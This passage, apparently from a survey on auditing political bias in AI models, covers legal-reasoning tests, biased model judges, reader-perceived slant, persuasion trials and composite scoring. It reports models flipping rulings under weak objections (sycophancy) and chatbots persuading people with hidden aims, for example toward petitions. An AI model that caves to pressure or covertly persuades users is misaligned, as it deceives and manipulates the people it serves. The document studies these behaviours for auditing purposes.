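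Posner and Saran's next experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute. A driver has injured a passenger, whose pain and suffering a court values at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. Wyoming courts must apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where both people live. The researchers also varied the location of the accident and which person seemed more sympathetic.

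GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same in its own tests. The 61 federal judges from the original experiment gave it 52% of the time, or about 61% if the eight versions are weighted equally. Sympathy for either person had no significant effect on the judges, but they seemed to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%. GPT-4o also tended to avoid the cap.

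GPT-5's perfect score depends partly on the answer key. Posner and Saran accept that South Dakota's looser test may give a judge room to choose the other state, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The score also doesn't contradict the low accuracy that Gubelmann and Hongler found, because they tested different models on a different task. GPT-5 had the full legal materials and a fairly mechanical question, while the constitutional datasets tested whether models could spot flaws in arguments.

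Neither experiment tested for political lean. Being a remorseful Croat or a paramedic doesn't indicate an American political affiliation. The aversion to the damages cap comes closest, since Republicans have long supported such limits, but a judge might avoid the cap simply because a badly injured person would lose half a million dollars. An auditor could easily adapt the design by keeping the accident, the law and the damages the same and making the driver a volunteer for one party or the other. If the model then applied the cap more often for Democratic drivers, neither the facts nor the law could justify the difference.

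### When the method decides the result

A model that always follows the law can still produce results that please one party, because people disagree about how to determine what the law is. Originalists hold that the constitution's meaning was fixed when its provisions were adopted, while living constitutionalists hold that it develops with society. In the United States, most originalists are conservative.

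Coan and Surden tested how much the choice of interpretive method matters. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old, to decide the questions from two Supreme Court cases. The cases were *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and the 2023 case that ended most affirmative action in university admissions. Both models followed the older precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action when the prompt specified no method, and also when it told them to decide as liberal living constitutionalists. When told to apply originalism, they voted to overrule the precedents.

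The models also reversed their rulings in every case when Coan and Surden replied with standard counterarguments that "any first-year law student could formulate". They call this sycophancy. It could also be a reasonable response to a good argument, but a model that changes its ruling every time someone objects has no stable position for an auditor to measure. A fair test would apply equally strong objections to liberal and conservative rulings, then compare how often the model reverses each.

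The default answers show how formalism can look like ideology. A model that follows precedent would have supported a right to abortion before *Dobbs* and would reject it now, without any change in its politics. In *Dobbs* itself, following precedent meant voting with the liberal dissenters. Some of the distance between the models and the conservative justices may therefore come from deference to older rulings. An auditor could check this with cases in which precedent favors a conservative result and the challenger wants a liberal one.

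Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", which holds that when a procedure removes a value judgement from one stage of interpretation, the judgement reappears at another. A court that tells a model to be an originalist has already made a contested choice, even if the model then applies the method evenly. Auditors should therefore publish the instruction along with the result. A ruling made under an originalist prompt is evidence of how the model applies originalism, but very weak evidence that the model leans conservative.

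Separating legal philosophy from politics is difficult even for trained readers. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators with legal training label court opinions on 14 dimensions, including whether an opinion followed the text or its purpose, and whether it reflected modern American conservatism or liberalism. Any two annotators agreed on the political dimension only 53% of the time, one of the lowest rates of the 14. Giving models the judges' full profiles improved their predictions of decisions by about 12 percentage points over having no profile, and removing the political dimension reduced that gain to about 10 points. The other dimensions may capture something separate from politics, or they may carry the same information as the political dimension.

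### One case, three measurements

In November 2020 the Supreme Court considered New York's pandemic limits on religious services, which capped attendance at 10 or 25 people in the worst-hit areas. The Catholic diocese of Brooklyn objected that many businesses faced no such cap. The Court blocked the limits by five votes to four, with Roberts and the three liberal justices dissenting.

Xu and colleagues' survey asked whether states can prohibit in-person religious gatherings despite the right to free exercise of religion. The question before the Court was narrower and concerned attendance limits and unequal treatment. Among respondents, 53.6% supported the Court's side, as did 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. If a model voted with the Court in six of 30 answers, or 20%, its support would be 34 points below the public's and nine points below that of Democrats.

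The justices' reasons could change that result. Roberts thought the limits might well be unconstitutional but saw no need to block them, because the governor had already eased them for these churches. The other dissenters gave more weight to the judgement of health officials. The table shows invented distances for a model that votes against the diocese for one reason or the other.

| Model's reason | To diocese | To New York | To Roberts |
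|---|---|---|---|
| The limits no longer apply to these churches | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Judges should defer to health officials in a pandemic | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

If a model gave the reason in the top row, its vote would count as "liberal" even though that reason doesn't address whether the state may limit worship. The applicant here is the conservative side, so an auditor who assumed that applicants are progressive would get the vote's political direction wrong.

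For the validity test, the auditor writes two arguments with the same form:

- A state may not apply a restriction that treats worship worse than comparable activities. This restriction treats worship worse than comparable activities. So the state may not apply it.
- A state may apply a restriction that treats worship no worse than comparable activities. This restriction treats worship no worse than comparable activities. So the state may apply it.

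Both arguments are valid, although their second premises can't both be true. The justices disagreed on this point. The majority compared churches with shops, while some of the dissenters compared them with concerts and lectures. The auditor adds an invalid version of each argument, in which the second premise describes a different restriction. If the model accepts 95% of the valid arguments and 10% of the invalid ones on both sides, it shows no lean in judging the logic. Its votes for New York would then have to have another source, such as its view of which activities are comparable.

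A model that recalls the case better might side with the diocese every time because the diocese won. To reduce that risk, the auditor could move the dispute to an invented state, change the attendance limits and supply the relevant precedents. The auditor could then replace the Catholic diocese with a progressive church that hosts the same number of people, which would change the politics without changing the law that applies. Replacing the congregation with a political rally would be a mistake, because the constitution protects worship and political assembly under different rules.

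## Checking the scoring against human readers

Even annotators with legal training agreed on the politics of a court opinion only about half the time, so a model's judgments of political texts also need checking. Most open-ended audits use a model as the judge because there is too much text for people to label. If the judge is politically biased, its errors affect the audited model's score.

### How a judge can lean

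In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models label news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly labelled 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. An audit that scored answers with such a model could label balanced answers as left-leaning and miss far-right ones.

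A judge's own opinions don't reveal which way it will err. A left-leaning judge might hide a lean by treating left-wing answers as neutral, or exaggerate one by labelling neutral articles as left-leaning. Models can also behave differently as judges than as writers. When researchers gave older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scenarios with no consensus answer, the models were fairly neutral in their own replies but took sides much more often when judging other replies.

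An auditor can reduce these errors by hiding who wrote each answer. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that information about a text's source changes how models evaluate it. When the judge compares two answers, the auditor should also run the comparison in both orders. Suppose a judge prefers the left-wing essay in 62 of 100 pairs when it comes first and in 46 when it comes second. The average preference for the left-wing essay is 54%, and the 16-point gap is the effect of the order.

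Abboud and colleagues studied models' answers about invented attacks between countries. They used Claude Opus 4.5 as their judge and tested no Anthropic models, so it never scored answers from its own family. When they rescored every pair with GLM-4.7, from a different company, both judges ranked the models consistently. Masking the countries' names changed the scores only slightly. Two people also rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores, and the main judge agreed reasonably well with them.

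### Labelling a sample by hand

Human labels are the main check on a judge, but the choice of sample can make the judge look better than it is. If the auditor picks answers that the judge scored as clearly left or clearly right, people will find them easy to label too. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how models' political neutrality changes with the language of the prompt, avoided this by drawing passages with a fixed random procedure that did not use their scores.

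The raters in that study scored each passage from +2 (clearly supports the position) to −2 (clearly opposes it), or marked it as too unclear to judge. They were told to rate the stance of the whole passage, ignoring whether they agreed with it and whether it was correct. The researchers finalized these instructions after a pilot.

A simple random sample may contain too few examples of a rare label to estimate how often the judge gets them wrong. If 3% of answers lean right, for example, a sample of 200 will have only about six of them. The auditor can sample extra answers on topics where right-leaning ones are more likely, then weight the results to match the full set.

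### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a judge and a human reader label the same 100 answers, with these invented results.

| | Judge: left | Judge: neutral | Judge: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: left | 13 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Reader: neutral | 9 | 60 | 1 | 70 |
| Reader: right | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 22 | 67 | 11 | 100 |

They agree on 13 + 60 + 10 = 83 answers. That sounds high, but a judge that called everything neutral would agree with the reader on 70. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

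κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers they agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on if each used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. In the example, *p*ₑ = 0.15 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.67 + 0.15 × 0.11 = 0.52, so κ = (0.83 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.65. The judge that called everything neutral would score 0. With only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for κ runs from about 0.49 to 0.80.

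Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. The reader found equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning answers, while the judge found twice as many left-leaning answers as right-leaning ones. An audit scored by this judge would report a net lean of 11 points to the left where the reader found none. Auditors should therefore publish the whole table, or at least both sets of totals.

### What published checks have found

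Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study of argument salience used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether an answer asserts, dismisses or omits an argument. On 200 cases, the model's kappa with the two human annotators was 0.90 and 0.89. This exceeded the usual benchmark, the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.85.

Agreement was weakest on dismissed arguments, at 78% to 82% for every pairing of judge and annotators. The finding that models dismiss authoritarian arguments more often than libertarian ones depends on this label. Random errors would mostly obscure that difference, but errors that favoured one side could create it. The published figures don't break down errors by political side.

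The check on how many words each argument received was less demanding, because the annotators saw the judge's tag for each sentence and marked it right or wrong instead of labelling the sentence blind. They accepted 88% to 89% of the tags. Someone who sees a proposed answer may accept a borderline choice they would not have made themselves.

People agree less when they have to decide which side a text favours. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, agreement between two experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way it leaned, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), human judges who labelled political documents as left, centre or right agreed only 64% of the time.

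Fu and colleagues compared the average score of three model judges with the average rating of three human volunteers on 100 answers. The correlation was 0.63, so the judges and volunteers could still disagree about many individual answers. The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by using the type of prompt on which the judges agreed least.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got a better result on 200 answers. The median of three judges correlated at 0.85 with the median of three annotators, while individual annotators correlated at 0.77 with each other. This doesn't establish that the judges were more reliable than people, because taking a median removes some of the individual variation that lowers the correlation between annotators. The two medians also fell on the same side of neutral for only 80.5% of the answers, and the correlation would be just as high if the judges had placed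 every answer one point further left.

### A bias that judge and labellers share

High agreement can also mean that the judge and the labellers make the same mistake. Suppose Democratic readers label 20 of 100 answers as left-leaning, Republican readers label those 20 and another 30 as left-leaning, and both groups label the rest as neutral. A judge that matches the Democrats exactly has a kappa of 1 with them and 0.40 with the Republicans. An auditor who had recruited only Democrats would find perfect agreement and would not learn that Republicans label 30 of the answers differently.

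Labellers should therefore come from both parties, and the auditor should report the judge's agreement with each group separately. The labellers' politics probably matter much more when they judge whether an essay is fair than when they judge, say, whether it mentions deterrence. Volunteers from a research lab, such as those in Fu and colleagues' check, may not represent both sides.

Combining judges from different companies doesn't solve this problem, because most companies' models lean the same way. Aldahoul and colleagues used three judges to score answers to political questions people had asked ChatGPT. They compared the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from five models, and shuffled the labels separately for each judge. A majority of judges had to agree on whether an answer was liberal, conservative or neutral. The share of liberal answers minus the share of conservative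 ones was 6.3 points for the original answers, 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 23.5 for Mistral Large 3, with the other three models in between.

Kappa between the judges averaged only 0.38. A majority vote removes some of the random errors behind this low agreement, but keeps any error that two judges share. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral each scored answers from their own company's models, although the paper describes the judges as coming from companies whose models were not being scored. The leftward lean fits other studies, but its size will remain uncertain until readers from both parties have checked the labels.

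### Asking ten thousand readers

An auditor can also make readers' judgements the main result. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall argues for this because the grades models give a text for political bias often differ from how Americans see it.

Hall worked with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer on the largest study of perceived slant, meaning the political lean that readers see in an answer. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each, of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared the answers head to head without knowing which model wrote them.

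Republican and Democratic readers largely agreed on the direction of the slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Readers saw a slant four times as large in OpenAI's models as in Google's. The overall averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so any slant that party supporters saw in those two was probably slight.

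Newer models have since replaced all 24. In a later round with five models released by late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left slant in three, and readers overall rated Grok the most left-leaning.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance. The answers then seemed less slanted to the left, especially to Republican readers, and readers rated them as better. Before this instruction, an answer from an Alibaba model supported abolishing the death penalty and didn't mention victims' families. A Google model's answer after the instruction included strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

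The neutral answers also used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often. Readers may have responded partly to these words rather than to a fairer choice of arguments. An auditor could test this by adding "This is a complex issue" to a one-sided answer and checking whether readers see less slant.

### What readers expect to see

Perceived slant may also depend on what readers already think of AI companies. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested the effect of expectations on 162 people who used GPT or Claude models for tasks unrelated to politics. Some read a description that made their model sound better than it was, and others read one that made it sound worse. Before using the model, the first group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the second at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close, even though the descriptions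 had no effect on the quality of the work.

Company reputation is unlikely to explain the difference between OpenAI and Google in the slant study, because readers didn't know who had made each model. But a general belief that AI is "woke" could have moved all the ratings to the left. That would make the neutral point unreliable but leave the ranking of models mostly intact. Democrats also saw a left slant, though they have less reason to expect one, which makes it less likely that expectations explain the whole result.

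A political experiment gives the objection more support. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic misconception with GPT-4.1, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. Afterwards, these people were more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, although its instructions were the same for everyone. The strongest version of the warning also led people to write and argue more, so some of the effect may come from differences in the conversations.

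An auditor could limit the effect of readers' expectations by mixing the model's answers with texts by people from each party, without revealing who wrote what. If readers then place the model close to the Democratic writers, general distrust of AI can't explain the result unless they can tell which texts a machine wrote. Accuracy needs a separate check because, as Hall accepts, readers may see a correct answer as slanted.

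### Whether a measured lean moves anyone

Readers can notice a slant without changing their minds, and might be influenced by one they don't notice. Aldahoul and colleagues tested how slant affects opinions in an experiment with 1,523 Americans. They recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance (preregistration).

Each participant considered one proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to no conversation, a balanced conversation, or a three-minute conversation with a model that had scored as liberal or conservative on that topic. The researchers told some of the liberal and conservative models to argue for their side, and told the others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

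| Result | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All liberal and conservative models | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) | +3.5 |
| Natural conversation | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | −0.2 |
| Arguing a side, relative to natural conversation | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) | +10.6 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that opinions moved towards the model's side. The average of 3.5 points depends on how many conversations of each kind the experiment included. Based on the other two results, roughly a third of the conversations seem to have been with models told to argue a side. With equal numbers of both kinds, the average would have been about 5 points. The 3.5-point average is therefore a poor estimate of how ordinary use affects people's opinions.

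Aldahoul and colleagues compare the 3.5 points with estimates that campaign advertisements move vote choice by about 0.7 to 2.3 points, though they acknowledge that policy views and votes are different outcomes. They define their main measure as the gap between people assigned to conservative and liberal models, but elsewhere describe the 3.5 points as a shift relative to having no conversation. If the 3.5 points are the gap, each side moved people by about half that much.

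The result for natural conversation rules out an odds ratio of 1.25 for each side, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. An effect of that size would raise support from 50% to about 56%. A shift of a percentage point or two remains possible.

The models may also have barely leaned in these conversations. Only 50% of the natural conversations ended on the side the model was supposed to favour, compared with 60% when it had instructions to argue. The researchers had chosen the models by their one-word survey answers, which can be a poor guide to what a model writes, as the earlier comparisons of forced and open answers showed. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about natural answers that do lean. The feminism experiment described earlier did find an effect without instructions to persuade.

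### Other persuasion trials

Most trials that find large effects give the model a position to argue for. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, researchers instructed the model to persuade people of the view that most economists hold. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning about bias, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Everyone in the study talked to the model, so part of the 1.20-point drop may come from answering the same question twice, but the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of the warning's effect.

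In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots tried to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing this aim. A comparison group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling. The persuasive conversations changed both people's views and their behaviour.

Hidden persuasion seems to be much less effective in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation devoted to persuasion moved attitudes in the same sample about ten times as much. One likely reason is that a passing mention in a conversation about something else contains far less argument. Users also rated the persuading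 chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

A change of opinion isn't always harmful, since someone who gives up a false belief about tax cuts is better informed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) therefore tests chatbots on proposals from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens study and discuss policies. A shift in people's opinions after talking to a chatbot would be less worrying if it matched the shift in those discussions than if it followed the model's own lean.

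## Combining several measures in one audit

A model can show political bias in its survey answers, its essays or its legal reasoning, and testing one gives little information about the others. Some researchers therefore run several tests on the same models and compare or combine the results.

### Three questionnaires and a news task

In a January 2026 paper, Sakhawat and colleagues audited 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced. Each model took each of three questionnaires ten times: the Political Compass Test, SapplyValues and 8 Values. SapplyValues has 46 statements and scores economics, state authority and cultural progressivism. 8 Values has 70 statements and gives four scores. Each model also rated about 1,000 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right).

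Economic scores on the compass and SapplyValues correlated moderately, at 0.55, but much of this comes from Grok 4, the least left-wing model on both. Without it, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.37. In a second test, with seven models and ten wordings, scores for the same trait on different questionnaires correlated at 0.82 on average. One unusual model may have affected this result too, since Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on the compass's economic axis and the other six scored between −2.5 and −6.3.

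The social results are less consistent. On the compass, 25 of the 26 models scored as libertarian. On SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 fell on the authoritarian side of the authority scale, though usually by less than two points. The correlation between these two scores was 0.05. The compass's social score correlated much more strongly with cultural progressivism (−0.64), so more progressive models tended to score as more libertarian.

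Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the compass's social axis mostly measures cultural traditionalism. But in both sizes of Llama 3 that they compared, the instruction-tuned version was more progressive than the base version on SapplyValues and more authoritarian on the compass, which doesn't fit that conclusion. The base models' answers may have been too noisy for this comparison to be reliable. Either way, a "libertarian" compass score is poor evidence that a model opposes state power.

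The researchers also found no significant relationship between a model's questionnaire scores and its errors in rating the news. Grok 4 rated articles 0.38 points to the left of the reference labels on average, while GPT-5 mini, among the most left-wing models on the compass, rated them only 0.15 points to the left.

The correlation between economic position and errors on economic news was 0.065, but this is weak evidence that no relationship exists. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.44. Nearly all the models were in the same quadrant of the compass, so there was little variation in position to correlate with errors. The reference labels also describe news outlets rather than articles, so a balanced article from a right-wing outlet counts as right-wing. The sample seems to have had only three far-left articles, so the finding that models recognise far-left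 content more often than far-right content is based on about 15 correct ratings.

A stronger test is to change a model's political leaning and measure the effect on its output in a practical task. Debevc and colleagues assigned political roles to Gemma and Qwen models, then had them decide whether each of 13,320 texts was hate speech. The role mattered less than the model's size or the group the text was about, and its effects didn't simply follow from its compass quadrant. Feng and colleagues had earlier traced political bias from training data into hate-speech and misinformation detectors, so a leaning from training may affect such tasks more than one from a prompt. An audit concerned with moderation should include a moderation task.

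### Four methods in one score

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, took the opposite approach and reduced several measures to a single ranking. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published the study in January 2025. It covered 20 chat models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used four methods:

- **Vocabulary.** Rozado found 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress used unusually often, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 for Republicans, such as "balanced budget". The score shows which party's use of these phrases a model's writing resembles more.
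- **Policy advice.** GPT-4o mini labelled the models' recommendations on 27 topics as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- **Sentiment.** GPT-4o mini also labelled how positively the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.
- **Questionnaires.** The models took three political tests, including the compass, ten times each.

Rozado converted each result to a z-score,

*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation,

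and averaged the four with equal weight. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B came out as the least biased chat model, followed by Grok. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most biased. Even the least biased models had a moderate left lean, according to Rozado, who accepts that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

A z-score of zero means that a model is average for the group, so the combined score can't show whether any of the models is neutral. Neutrality has to be judged from the separate results, where the zero point is also uncertain. Rozado checked the vocabulary method on 48 news outlets, where it correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of their bias. But Rozado notes that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, which would make neutral writing look slightly Democratic.

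Incoherent writing can also make a model seem neutral. The base models in the study scored as less biased than every chat model, and Rozado suspects that incoherent answers may have diluted their political lean. Incoherence could also have lowered the bias score of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small chat model.

### The case for a single score

Averaging several measures can cancel some of their errors. If *k* measures have errors of the same size σ, and any two of those errors have a correlation of ρ, then the error of their average is

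σ × √((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*).

Averaging four measures with equally large errors halves the error if those errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 21% if the correlation between each pair is 0.5. The errors in Rozado's measures were probably correlated, because the vocabulary score used the same texts as the advice and sentiment scores, and a single model labelled the texts for both the advice and sentiment scores.

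A single score is also convenient for tracking a model over time. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives a single even-handedness figure for each new model. OpenAI combines its measures of five kinds of biased behaviour into one score, which let it report an overall improvement in GPT-5. It also checked each kind separately and found that GPT-5 did better on all five. Without that check, a large improvement in one could have hidden a decline in another.

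Government buyers have the strongest reason to want a single score, since they have to accept or reject a product. Rozado recommends procurement standards for bias and continuous monitoring by independent organisations. An agency could reach a decision without averaging by setting a minimum score for each measure that matters to its work, so that a high score on essays can't make up for uneven refusals.

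An audit can set only a few minimum passing scores. If each test wrongly fails a fair model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 40% of fair models will fail at least one of ten tests. Anthropic similarly says that the more dimensions its own test includes, the less likely any model is to count as even-handed.

### The case for a profile

A profile reports each measure separately. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan do this because a response can put an argument first but barely develop it, or discuss it at length only to reject it. Averaging the measures would remove the information the researchers set out to collect.

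Separate scores also help a developer decide what to fix. Fu and colleagues had three judge models score each answer's stance from −10 to +10 and check it for four problems:

- treating one position as the only defensible one
- loaded or unevenly hedged wording
- leaving out one side's facts or arguments
- moral judgements that go beyond the evidence

Two answers with a stance score of −3 might need completely different corrections, one to its wording and the other to its facts.

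Anthropic's comparison from November 2025 shows how much a ranking can depend on the measures used. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on even-handedness. If acknowledging opposing perspectives had counted equally, Claude Opus 4.1 would have led and Gemini would have fallen to fourth or lower. Neither ranking is the correct one, because people disagree about whether a persuasive essay should include the other side's case.

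### Same total, opposite profiles

Suppose an auditor has put four measures on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and gets these invented results.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Paired essays | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Framing of news summaries | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Judging legal arguments | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Models A and B have the same average score, but a newspaper that wants summaries should prefer model B, and a legal aid charity should prefer model A. If the newspaper gives framing 70% of the weight and the other measures 10% each, model A scores −0.34 and model B scores −0.10. If the charity gives legal arguments 70% and the other measures 10% each, model A scores −0.10 and model B scores −0.34.

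For any set of weights *w* that add up to 1, the difference between the models is

*A* − *B* = 0.4 × (*w*_essays + *w*_legal − *w*_survey − *w*_framing).

Model A therefore scores further left whenever survey answers and framing together get more than half the weight. An auditor who chose the weights after seeing the results could make either model score further left.

Using z-scores doesn't avoid this choice, because dividing by the standard deviations also weights the measures. Suppose model C is 2 points to the left of model D on a questionnaire, and D is 0.3 points to the left of C on framing. If the standard deviations are 1 and 0.2, C is 2 units further left on the questionnaire and D is 1.5 units further left on framing, so C has the more left-wing average. If adding an extreme model to the audit doubles the questionnaire's standard deviation but leaves the other unchanged, C is only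 1 unit further left on the questionnaire. D then has the more left-wing average, although neither model's raw scores have changed.

An auditor who has to publish a total score should choose the weights in advance and report how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. Topics need weights too. Anthropic counted all its topics equally but suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to those that matter most to the public.

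### The main designs compared

The table covers the typical version of each design. Costs are rough and relative to one another.

| Design | What it observes | Reference point | Cost | Chief confound | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass test | Agreement with 62 fixed statements | Centre of the test's own scale | Low | Question wording and answer format | An update moved the model's score |
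| Ideal points | Votes on bills or survey items | Legislators or voters | Medium: needs human records | A habit of saying yes | The model answers more like one party than the other |
| Writing tasks | The side a text takes when the user picks none | Neutral text or party positions | High: thousands of long texts | Topics worded as goals | The model favours one side of an issue by default |
| Paired prompts | Differences between answers to opposite requests | Equal treatment | Medium | Pairs that deserve different answers | The model gives one side more help |
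| Framing | Aspects, names and tone | News coverage, or the same text with another name | High: frames are hard to label | Real differences between people or events | The model stresses different aspects from the reference texts |
| Argument salience | Inclusion, space, order and commitment | A balanced list of arguments | High: several labels per answer | Gaps in the list | The model gives one side's listed arguments more emphasis |
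| Inference tests | Which arguments the model accepts as valid | Logic | Low: the correct answers are known | Particular names and irrelevant details | The model is more lenient towards one side's arguments |
| Court cases | Rulings and the reasons for them | Judges, the public or the law | Medium: suitable cases are scarce | Memory of the real outcome | The ruling changes when only the parties' politics change |

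The person asking can affect the results of all eight designs, and agreement between tests doesn't rule this out. The three questionnaires that Törnberg and Schimmel used gave consistent results until the asker changed.

### Planning the audit

Suppose a public library wants a chatbot to summarise state ballot measures in about 150 words.

1. **Start from the deployment.** The auditor tests the chatbot the library will use, with its standing instructions and search tools, and asks for 150-word summaries. A compass test would be cheaper but wouldn't test summaries.

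2. **Choose at least two measures with different confounds.** Argument salience suits the summaries, and paired prompts suit users who ask for one side's case. A gap in the list of arguments can't affect the paired test, and a badly matched pair can't affect the salience scores. Two questionnaires would be a worse combination because both force a choice.

3. **Vary the wording and the asker.** The ten wordings that Sakhawat and colleagues tried moved their seven models' compass scores by a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 points, much less than earlier researchers had found for GPT-3.5. They didn't vary the language or the order of the options, though, so other set-ups could still matter. The auditor should also repeat some questions as a Democrat, as a Republican and with an irrelevant personal detail.

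4. **Check the judge against people from both parties.** Agreement between models isn't enough. In Anthropic's test, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with each other more often than human graders did in a similar exercise, where agreement was 85%. The choice of judge can also change a result considerably. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured how often a change of political terminology reversed the side a model supported, and the figure for seven open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge.

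5. **Calculate intervals across issues.** If scores vary between issues with a standard deviation of 0.30, an audit of 25 issues has a 95% margin of about ±0.12. Asking about the same issues more often barely narrows it, but 100 issues would reduce it to ±0.06.

6. **Count refusals by issue and side.** A low overall refusal rate can hide an issue on which a model never answers. In the study by Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, Gemma 4 31B refused all 30 requests about prostitution.

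Repeated answers can also exaggerate the evidence for differences between models. Sakhawat and colleagues found closed models more culturally progressive than open ones, with average scores of 4.5 and 2.6, and reported a *p*-value below 10⁻²⁴. Each group had 110 scores, but these came from only 11 models run ten times each. With one score per model, the difference would probably still be significant, but the *p*-value would be much larger.

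Refusals also limit what an auditor can conclude from the remaining answers. Suppose a model refuses 20% of requests on an issue and averages −0.10 on the rest. If the missing answers could have scored anywhere from −1 to +1, the average for all requests could be anywhere from −0.28 to +0.12, so the auditor can't tell which way the model would have leaned if it had answered everything.

### When the measures disagree

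Two measures of political bias can give different results and both be accurate. For example, a model may give left-wing survey answers and still write equally good essays for either side. A library should give more weight to the essays, while a company that uses a model to simulate survey respondents should give more weight to the survey.

The answer format can change the size of an effect even when the question stays the same. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that changing political terms affected multiple-choice answers more than open-ended ones in nine of ten models, while changing a question's premise affected open-ended answers more in eight of ten. Open-ended answers also varied more between runs. Because neither format is consistently more sensitive, an auditor can't convert results from one to the other. *Whose Side Are You On?* also reports limited consistency between ways of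 prompting models about politicians' posts.

When two measures that should agree don't, the auditor can use their confounds to design another test. Suppose a model's essays favour the left but its paired answers treat both sides evenly. The essay topics might be worded as progressive goals, such as "reducing inequality". The auditor could add conservative goals, such as "reducing crime", and then reword both kinds as neutral subjects. If the lean disappears with the neutral wording, the original wording was probably responsible. If it remains, the model probably has a default preference that doesn't show when a user asks for a particular side.

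Rozado's results for base models are harder to reconcile. The questionnaires put them near the centre, while the other three methods found a mild left lean. Those three methods shared texts and a labelling model, so their agreement isn't a good reason to favour their result. The base models' incoherent answers to the questionnaires could explain the difference. Having the models continue a text would be a better check than giving them another questionnaire.

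If the auditor can't explain why two measures disagree, they should report both results and rely most on the measure closest to the deployment, provided they chose that measure before seeing the scores. Averaging −0.40 and 0.00 to get −0.20 would give a figure that neither test supports.

### A reporting checklist

A published audit should include:

- the exact model version, test dates, route (API or consumer product), language, temperature, tools and standing instructions
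- the reference point for each measure, and why it suits the deployment
- all prompts, including the wordings and descriptions of the asker
- the number of issues, and of answers per issue
- the judge model, its instructions, and a table of its labels against those of readers from each party
- every measure's score by issue, with its direction and a 95% interval
- refusals and unusable answers by issue, side and type of asker
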